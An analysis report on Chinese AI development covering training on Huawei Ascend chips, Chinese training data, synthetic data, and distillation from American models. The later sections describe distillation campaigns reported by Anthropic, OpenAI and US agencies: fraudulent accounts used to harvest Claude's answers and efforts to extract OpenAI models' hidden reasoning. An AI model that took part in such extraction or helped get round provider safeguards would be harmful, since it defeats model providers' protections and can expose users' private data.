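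| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | More than 50,000, maker undisclosed | All training |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training |

### Huawei succeeds and DeepSeek fails

Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE to suit its Ascend chip. It simulated about 10,000 possible designs and chose one whose matrices divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip multiplies. In Huawei's own comparison, the model scored about as well as DeepSeek's R1, then four months old. It got 81.3 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 for R1, and 64.3 percent on a programming test, compared with 65.9. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, it would have needed nearly eight months to process 30 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model in 2026.

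According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried the same year to train its next model, R2, on Ascends, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei could evidently train a model it had designed for its own chips, but could not yet make them work for a customer whose model was designed differently. That was more than a year ago, and the software has improved since.

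### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a food-delivery company, carried out the largest of these runs. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the model, about 48 billion of them active. A copy of the company's description, *LongCat 2.0 bucket*, lists more than 35 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pre-training used no Nvidia hardware, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*.

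Meituan has not named the chip, but it disclosed that each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that it was probably Huawei's older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar, because the 910C has 128. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs reports that others think it was the 910C, because each of that chip's two dies has 64 gigabytes. If they are right and Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators were only 25,000 finished chips.

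Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run took about 33 days, assuming 910B-class chips and 30 percent utilisation. Meituan says no training problem ever forced it to return to an earlier version of the model. Outsiders cannot check this, and the company has not published its utilisation, failure rate or run length. The model is competent but not outstanding, performing close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, in independent tests. The chips may not be the reason, since DeepSeek made a stronger model with about the same amount of computation. Meituan may have had poorer data or less experience.

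### Xing4.1 and other runs of late 2026

China Telecom has explained its methods more fully than Meituan has. It worked with Huawei to adapt the model to the 910C, which is good at multiplying large matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory. The model has 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which raised training speed by about 10 percent. In tests on 1,024 chips, changes to how the chips share the model and update its parameters cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 28.9 seconds.

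Pre-training definitely took place on Ascends, but the report does not name the chips used for post-training. The press article *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) says that everything from pre-training to serving took place on the 8,192 Ascends. China Telecom has not published a utilisation figure or the number of training tokens. If the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of LongCat's total.

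On SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests, the model tied for third on agent tasks, with 96.2 points, and came third in programming, with 73.3 (量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026)). These are good results for a fairly small model. But scores on the agent test are so close to 100 that it can no longer separate good models from the best. Its two leaders, at 96.6, were the "Flash" models of DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are lighter than those companies' flagships.

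Other cases are smaller or less well documented. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) covers models trained on local chips, including Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image. Another image model, JuZhou 1.0, used 224 accelerators from Hygon, a Chinese rival of Huawei (*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, 2026). Neither model shows whether domestic chips can train a frontier language model. ByteDance says it has pre-trained its Seed-OSS language models on domestic chips and wants to use the experience for larger runs, but Chi and Xu don't give the size of the models or the number of chips.

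### What Ascends did for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascends. Reuters later reported that Ascends had been used for some of the training. Huawei did not say which stage, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find no evidence that it was pre-training. Reinforcement learning is more likely, because the model spends most of that stage generating text, much as it does when serving users.

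In June, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, working with Huawei and two other research institutions, reportedly completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips (Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). DeepSeek had no announced part in this. The institutions trained DeepSeek's finished model further on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. Its average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.16 to 77.33 percent.

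The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is much harder than serving the model and places demands on memory and communication similar to those of pre-training. But the run was short, used a specialised set of examples, started from a model that already worked and did not include reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a customer can adapt a frontier-sized model on Ascends, but it does not establish whether DeepSeek could have created the model on them.

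### The leaked DeepSeek remarks

In July 2026, a transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the meeting to May and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. However, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the leak, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

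Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio against published specifications and their own model of how the chips perform. They compared Huawei's 950DT with the GB300, Nvidia's version of the B300 for large linked systems:

| What the comparison measures | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
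|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Rated arithmetic, or serving users | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for serving users. For training, 16,000 Ascends would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's chips. This figure is the least certain of the three, because it depends on assumptions about delays and failures and nobody has published a direct comparison. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the 16,000 chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training.

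凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, also reports Liang saying that the software and tools around Chinese chips are fine and that production capacity is the bottleneck. The memory shortage is evidence that he was right about capacity. He was probably too generous about the software, given what had happened to R2. He was also asking investors for money and relying on Huawei for chips, so he had reasons to sound confident.

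DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly also claimed that Huawei could replace Nvidia within a year (TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026)). This is possible for DeepSeek alone. The digest puts the company's compute at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, which on paper equals about 40,000 Ascend 950s, a small part of Huawei's output for 2026. Replacing Nvidia across China in that time is not realistic, because Chinese developers use foreign chips equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, more than twice what Huawei will make this year.

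Liang's plans suggest the switch had barely begun. He told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips no earlier than the last quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*).

### Training without foreign chips

If Meituan's account is true, LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that a Chinese company can pre-train a very large model without buying, smuggling or renting Nvidia chips. China Telecom's run, which is smaller but much better documented, supports the same conclusion. Such training is independent only in the sense that it uses no foreign chips, because Chinese chips can still contain foreign parts. The 910C, for example, often contains dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

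Shen wrote in June 2026 that none of China's best models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs. If so, the two companies probably have good reasons, since they know both kinds of chip well.

A model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be a harder test, since it needs about twice as much computation as LongCat. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train one in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. But the final run may be a fifth or less of the total computation. They think a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year to complete the whole programme, including experiments and post-training. Huawei should finish about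 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for roughly three to six such programmes if no other customers received any.

Larger attempts have begun. China Telecom is training models with around a trillion parameters on Ascend chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to a November headline carried by 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). Qwen would be the more informative case because it is already among China's leading models, so a drop in quality or a long delay would be easy to see.

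## Training data

Chinese text for training models is scarce on the open web. Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a version of this argument published in The Economist in May 2023, citing a count in which 56 percent of websites were in English and 1.5 percent in Chinese. Chinese people mostly use the internet through apps such as WeChat and Weibo, where search engines cannot reach much of what they post. Some older Chinese web pages have also disappeared because sites closed or censors deleted them.

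Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that the United States has a much larger stock of internet text and publications, especially in science and technology, because most of this material is in English. They also argue that censorship and government offices that do not share data lower the quality of China's data.

### How much of the web is in Chinese

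Many training corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation adds to every month. The November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl runs a language-detection program on each HTML page and counts the language it lists first. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at 42.1 percent of pages and Chinese at 5.6 percent.

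Other counts give very different figures. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, the series The Economist used, put Chinese at 1.3 percent of websites in August 2026. An undated count by another crawler, *What languages does the web speak?*, puts it at roughly 10 percent. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of Common Crawl's news archive, contains 507 million English articles and fewer than 16 million Chinese ones.

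The highest estimate comes from OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* puts Chinese almost level with English.

| What the source counts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Common Crawl | 42.1% | 5.6% |
| Websites (W3Techs) | 49.5% | 1.3% |
| Websites (*What languages does the web speak?*) | 51% | About 10% |
| News articles, 2016–2026 (*Infini-News*) | 37% | 1.1% |
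| Pages on the million most-visited sites (OBDILCI) | 21.8% | 2.8% |
| Pages on the whole web (OBDILCI) | 20.1% | 19.0% |

OBDILCI's *English@Web-W3Techs Bias* argues that W3Techs roughly doubles the English share by ignoring that many sites come in several languages. Lists of the most-visited sites also favour Western ones, and OBDILCI suspects that the Chinese sites on them are mostly those that Chinese speakers abroad use. These criticisms are fair, but OBDILCI's own figure for the whole web comes from a model, not a direct count. Common Crawl's 5.6 percent is the most relevant figure for a developer who starts from that archive. If OBDILCI is right, a Chinese company that ran its own crawler could find much more Chinese text.

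Much of the Chinese text in Common Crawl is also junk. For *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a tokenizer on samples of it. A tokenizer turns frequent strings of characters into tokens, so phrases that spam pages often repeat become tokens. A language model then used web searches to sort the tokens into categories. In the 2026 sample, 79.5 percent of the tokens the researchers counted belonged to pornography, gambling and other unwanted categories, up from 38 percent in 2025.

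That figure probably overstates the problem. Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, and most ordinary Chinese words have one or two. The share also rose from 35 percent in 2021 to 63 percent in 2023, then fell back to 35 percent in 2024. In five Chinese corpora whose makers had carefully chosen or filtered their sources, the share was below 1 percent. A developer can therefore get clean Chinese text, but only by discarding a lot.

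### English text and code in Chinese corpora

The shortage of Chinese text matters less because Chinese developers also train on the English web and public code, which they can download like anyone else. Their corpora are large, and Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) and Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) both give the total size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep theirs secret, so the best comparison is with smaller developers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Arcee AI, gives a total, as do the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), from two South Korean companies. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two more open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

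| Model | Developer | Training tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, China | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 33 trillion | Maths, code, web pages, long documents |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | 28.5 trillion | Web pages, code, maths, science |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | 15.5 trillion | Web pages, code, maths, reference knowledge |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | 17 trillion | Web pages, code, science, much of it synthetic |
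| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, US | 11.2 trillion | |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, US | 6.1 trillion | |
| Solar Open | Upstage, South Korea | 19.7 trillion | 66% English, 19% maths and code, 6% Korean |
| Motif 3 | Motif, South Korea | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from Nvidia's open Nemotron data |

These totals are only roughly comparable, because each tokenizer divides text differently. Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. Moonshot later made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media (SiliconANGLE, 2026), for a total of about 30 trillion. For Kimi K3, Moonshot published its data collection method but not the datasets (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*).

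Chinese developers say little about how much of their training text is in each language. A developer whose own language is rare online can supplement it with English text. Korean accounts for under 1 percent of websites by W3Techs' count, and Upstage trained Solar Open on about twelve tokens of English for each token of general Korean text. A Chinese developer can do the same, and has more text in its own language than Upstage had. A developer can also leave most of the collecting and cleaning to others, as Motif did by relying on Nemotron data.

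Code and mathematics are less tied to any human language. For GLM-5, Z.ai took new copies of major code-hosting platforms and increased its distinct code tokens by 28 percent. For V4, DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, and expanded its multilingual corpus to cover obscure facts about different cultures, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

### How skills carry over between languages

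Training on English text can help a Chinese developer improve a model's answers in Chinese, because text in every language adjusts many of the same parameters. A method for checking a sum or planning a series of steps does not depend much on the language used, so practice in one language usually improves performance in others.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. Researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles in one language, then tested it on the same kinds of puzzle in 14 languages. The table shows the gain over the original model in percentage points, averaged over eight attempts at each puzzle.

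| Language of training | Gain in English | Gain in Chinese | Average gain, 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.4 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Chinese | 7.2 | 14.9 | 8.9 |

Training in English improved the model's Chinese results nearly three-quarters as much as its English ones. Even Swahili and Telugu results rose, by 6.8 and 6.5 points. Training in Chinese improved its Chinese results most, and its English results improved about half as much. The reward in the Chinese run was meant to make the model reason in English as well, but the model still reasoned in Chinese 93 percent of the time, so the run is a reasonable test of training in Chinese.

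The experiment is limited because the model had already been pre-trained on a great deal of text in both languages, and because the tasks were puzzles, which test reasoning more than knowledge. Even if skills transfer well between languages, a model cannot learn from English text a fact that appears only in Chinese, such as one about a Chinese court. Any developer therefore has a reason to want Chinese text, but Chinese developers are better placed than American ones to get it. For science and code, where developers compete hardest, English text should be nearly as useful for training a Chinese model as an American one.

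### Expert problems and task environments

In 2025 and 2026, developers were putting much of their effort into data they could not simply collect from the web. Reinforcement learning needs problems with answers that a program or another model can check. The problems must also be hard but solvable, because a model learns almost nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves.

Z.ai built some of its maths and science problems with outside annotation companies, which hire people to write and label training examples. It kept the problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. It also added answers by human experts, because models that learn only from other models tend to become wordy and formulaic. China has plenty of graduates who could do this work, but access to American models made it easier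 for Z.ai to choose problems of the right difficulty.

To train agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a developer has to build environments, each with a task, a computer workspace and a test of the result. A common method starts with a bug in a public software project that its programmers have already fixed. The developer restores the code to its state before the fix and gives it to the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands, often for many steps. A script then tests the program, and the model receives a reward if the program passes.

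Alibaba's *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a way to build millions of software environments for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training in these environments raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from about 32 to 42 percent on a test of bug-fixing in several programming languages. Alibaba also applied the method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Z.ai built more than 10,000 software environments for GLM-5. For an earlier stage of training, it assembled about 10 million pairs of problem reports and proposed code changes, totaling about 160 billion tokens.

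Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes in training and evaluating Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Many of these were probably used for repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the number is a better measure of Moonshot's computing effort than of the variety of its data. Still, companies working on this scale are unlikely to have a basic shortage of training environments. American developers may have better ones, especially for professional work outside software, but they do not publish enough to allow a comparison.

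### Records of real use

A company that runs a popular chatbot can see what people ask, where the model fails and which answers users reject. China seems to be behind in this kind of data. Guo and Xu compare ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users with 10 to 150 million monthly users each for Ernie Bot, Qwen and DeepSeek. Since a monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one, the gap in weekly users is even wider. However, the comparison leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

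Open-weight models widen the gap, because a company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines sends no records back to DeepSeek. Guo and Xu also point out that winning users takes a lot of compute. When Moonshot had to turn away subscribers to Kimi K3, it lost their feedback as well as their subscription fees. More chips would therefore give Chinese developers more of this kind of data.

The division of China's internet into closed apps may be a bigger problem for its start-ups than for its largest companies. Tencent owns WeChat, so it is better placed than any rival to train on the public articles there, though privacy law limits what it can do with personal messages. DeepSeek and Moonshot, like OpenAI, lack Tencent's access to WeChat.

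### Synthetic data

Developers everywhere now supplement limited human text with text written by models. Moonshot did this for Kimi K2 because a model trained too often on the same good text starts to memorise it. charles2530 (2025) explains in *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* that Moonshot had a model rewrite reference and mathematical texts in different styles and from different points of view, working through long documents one piece at a time. K2 could then learn the same content from several versions.

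Synthetic training data is at least as common outside China. For Trinity Large, Arcee's partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens for Solar Open, and synthetic text made up as much as 64 percent of the training data in the later phases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, lists about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and nearly 17 percent of the corpus consists of worked solutions to problems.

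Developers disagree about how to use model-written text safely in training. Such text tends to repeat a few patterns, and a model that learns from too much of it may lose variety and accuracy. DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its web data for this reason, and Z.ai tried to keep AI-written text out of its maths and science collection for pre-training. The K2-Horizon team instead generated varied text and did not check whether it was correct, because strict checks would have removed too much of the variety. Both approaches may be sensible, since a team knows more about text it generates itself than about text it finds on the web.

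The compute needed to generate text is not prohibitive. At about two operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could generate 8 trillion tokens with about 7.8 × 10^23 operations (2 × 49 billion × 8 trillion), or 8 percent of what its pre-training took. The share of chip time would be larger, because memory speed limits text generation. A smaller model would need less compute. Chinese developers can also save effort by training on the outputs of stronger American models, though this makes them partly dependent on those models.

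### State data programmes

The Chinese government has tried to increase the supply of data. In 2023 it set up the National Data Administration, which has since promoted "high-quality datasets" for AI. MERICS describes a programme in which the city of Beijing opened selected public datasets for model training and expected the stronger companies to share computing power and technology in return.

The Chinese state has given AI companies data before, including surveillance material that SenseTime and Megvii used to build excellent face-recognition systems. But face recognition needs many examples of one kind of thing, while a language model needs text on almost every subject. Government records could still be valuable for specialised work in law, medicine or industry, if the offices that hold them agree to share them.

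MERICS thought it might be too early to judge whether Beijing's wider efforts were working. There is still no good public evidence that state data has improved a leading model, and the number of datasets is little guide to their value without a direct test. Such a test would train two models in the same way, one with the state's data and one with an equal amount of ordinary text, and compare them.

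### Copyright and privacy

American and Chinese law both restrict training data. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but did not allow it to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Under China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, developers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent to use personal information where the law requires it. The rules also exclude some sources on political grounds.

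The April 2023 draft rules would have required developers to verify that their training data was true, but the final rules require only effective measures to improve its accuracy. MERICS thinks the regulator relaxed its plans to help Chinese companies compete. Copyright and privacy rules burden developers in both countries, but the leading ones have continued to train on web text.

### Whether the shortage is China's own

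All developers are running short of good human text, hard problems and realistic training environments. Chinese developers also have fewer users, partly because of the chip shortage, and the Chinese web is a poor source of text, though they can largely make up for this with English text.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that data did not limit V4. The corpus contained more than 32 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on it only about once. A company short of text would have repeated it several times.

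With more chips, Chinese developers would need more training text. Developers usually divide extra compute about equally between a larger model and more text, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as many tokens (the square root of ten). For DeepSeek, that would mean more than 100 trillion tokens. American companies have far more compute, so they should be the first to need that much text, and Chinese developers will be able to use the methods they publish for meeting that need.

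## Distillation from American models

Chinese developers can also get training data by asking American models questions and training their own models on the answers. This is called distillation, and DeepSeek used the same technique to combine its own specialist models into V4. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. A student whose teacher belongs to an American company fails the third test of independence, whatever chips it was trained on. American officials and companies say distillation from American models explains much of China's recent progress.

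### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer first collects prompts for the skills it wants the student model to learn, such as fixing software bugs. It sends the prompts to the teacher model and saves the answers, along with any visible reasoning or use of software tools. It then throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Each remaining prompt and answer becomes a training example. The student predicts the answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's tokens more probable.

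A developer that owns the teacher can do more than copy its text. Before a model writes a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. The student can learn to match the whole list by minimising this loss at each position in the text:

L = Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p_T is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S is the student's. If the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the student gives them 40, 40 and 20, the loss is about 0.18. It falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

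A commercial service normally returns only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Customers rarely need the full list, and it would make the model easier to copy. The student then has to use a simpler loss:

L = −log p_S(y)

Here y is the token the teacher wrote. One answer doesn't show whether the teacher gave that word a probability of 70 percent or 99 percent. Over many answers, however, the three words turn up about 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the average loss is lowest when the student gives them those probabilities. Training on text alone therefore teaches the student the same probabilities, but it takes more examples.

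Distillation saves data because the teacher model's answers can replace many that human experts would otherwise write. It saves compute mainly in reinforcement learning. A developer whose model solves a hard task once in a thousand attempts has to generate a thousand attempts to get one success. A teacher that solves the task half the time needs only two, and it runs on the American company's chips. Avoiding those attempts is especially useful to a Chinese developer because generating text depends on fast memory, which China lacks.

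Distillation helps much less with pre-training. A hundred million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 200 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. A developer still needs its own chips and large body of text to pre-train a model good enough to make distillation worthwhile.

Both losses train the student to match the teacher, including its mistakes, and neither rewards a better answer. A student can still outperform its teacher on some tasks if the developer combines several teachers, keeps only answers that pass a test, or adds reinforcement learning afterwards. But the student cannot copy a solution to a problem that none of its teachers can solve.

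### The companies' disclosures

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on the answers of its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since then, including a much larger one by Alibaba. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot that month.

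| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
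| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | |

Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign took place between May and July, which works out to an average of about 1.6 million exchanges a day. It says Claude's answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training environments and study model designs. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Reuters report carried by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

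Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot also fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If the allegation is true, the companies were also making up for their shortage of good records of real use, and compromising their customers' privacy to do so.

In its campaign, DeepSeek also used Claude as a teacher in two other ways. It had Claude grade answers against criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from forbidden subjects. Z.ai relied less heavily on American models when it used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to choose problems for GLM-5.

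OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract its models' protected reasoning, which users do not normally see. This reasoning is more valuable to a student model than a final answer because it shows each step. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

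The US government agrees with the companies and goes further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". That seems overstated. Billions of tokens could matter a great deal in post-training, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also pre-train on tens of trillions of tokens and design their own models.

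Anthropic has good evidence about who used its service, since it can see the accounts and the traffic. It says it traced some of the activity to specific DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It has much less evidence about what happened to the answers inside companies it cannot inspect. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells the models in question and supports export controls. It argues that rapid Chinese progress does not show the controls have failed, because the progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

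### The accusation over Kimi K3

The most prominent dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, a week after its release, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

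A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X the next day. He argued that because Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published both Chow's and Shen's articles. Moonshot also has an interest in rejecting the charge, because its reputation rests partly on the claim that a chip shortage made it unusually efficient.

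Xian's dates are incomplete. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) says that Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June and that a US export-control order then suspended access until 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected some answers in June, before the suspension.

Fifteen days was also long enough for a late round of training, though far too short to train K3 from scratch. Training K3 on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's text would take about 6.2 × 10^22 operations (6 × 104 billion × 100 billion). At the utilisation Denain and Wu assume, 10,000 H800s could do that in 5 to 12 hours. Collecting and checking the answers would take longer. So Fable cannot be the source of most of K3's ability, but it may have contributed to the last stage of training.

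The case that Moonshot learned from older Claude models is stronger. Anthropic reported the first 3.4 million exchanges five months before K3 came out. The campaign OpenAI described is weaker evidence about K3, since it began only about two weeks before the release and would have been more useful for Moonshot's next model. Somebody did try to distil Fable, since Anthropic says that one distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, and that it had seen no attempts on Mythos itself.

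### How much distillation contributes

The number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried to learn from a teacher model, but not how much its own model improved. Measuring that improvement requires training the same student model with and without the teacher and comparing the results.

DeepSeek published a comparison of this kind in its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and another on about 800,000 examples generated by R1, its own much larger reasoning model. On the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition, the copy trained without a teacher solved 47.0 percent, the distilled copy 72.6 percent, and R1 itself 79.8 percent. Distillation thus closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the first copy and R1, and it used less compute than reinforcement learning.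 DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

That experiment is good evidence that distillation works, but it probably overstates how much a model like K3 would gain. R1 was far larger than its student, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can learn a great deal from its own attempts, so it gains less from a teacher.

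An earlier experiment found a smaller effect. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on skills that the training examples did not cover well. The researchers thought open developers would gain more from better base models than from imitation. Chinese developers have since built better base models, which may be why distillation now helps them more than it helped the models in the 2023 experiment.

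Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can give "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and agent tasks, even with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from examples that contain little about either. This fits the idea that a student model learns general ways of reasoning as well as particular answers. But Anthropic does not say how large the gains were, and it cannot know how well Alibaba or Moonshot used what they collected.

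The 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are too few to account for much of a model like V4. DeepSeek used more than five times as many examples to distil R1 into a small model. The exchanges could still have improved some skills, particularly if Claude's grades were good. The three US agencies say DeepSeek had also distilled other American models for R1 and V3, so the Claude exchanges may be only part of the total. On an average day, Alibaba collected ten times as many exchanges as the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek, so distillation may well have mattered much more for Qwen.

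Some researchers look for traces of the teacher model in the student, such as unusual phrases, shared mistakes, or the student identifying itself as Claude. These signs are hard to interpret because chatbot transcripts are now common on the web, and a developer can pick them up without sending the teacher a single prompt. Moonshot released K3's parameters on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*), so outsiders can measure the probability K3 assigns to any piece of Claude's writing. Even a strong match would show only that K3 had learned from such text, not how much the text had improved it.

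### Tighter access and the delay of GLM-5.5

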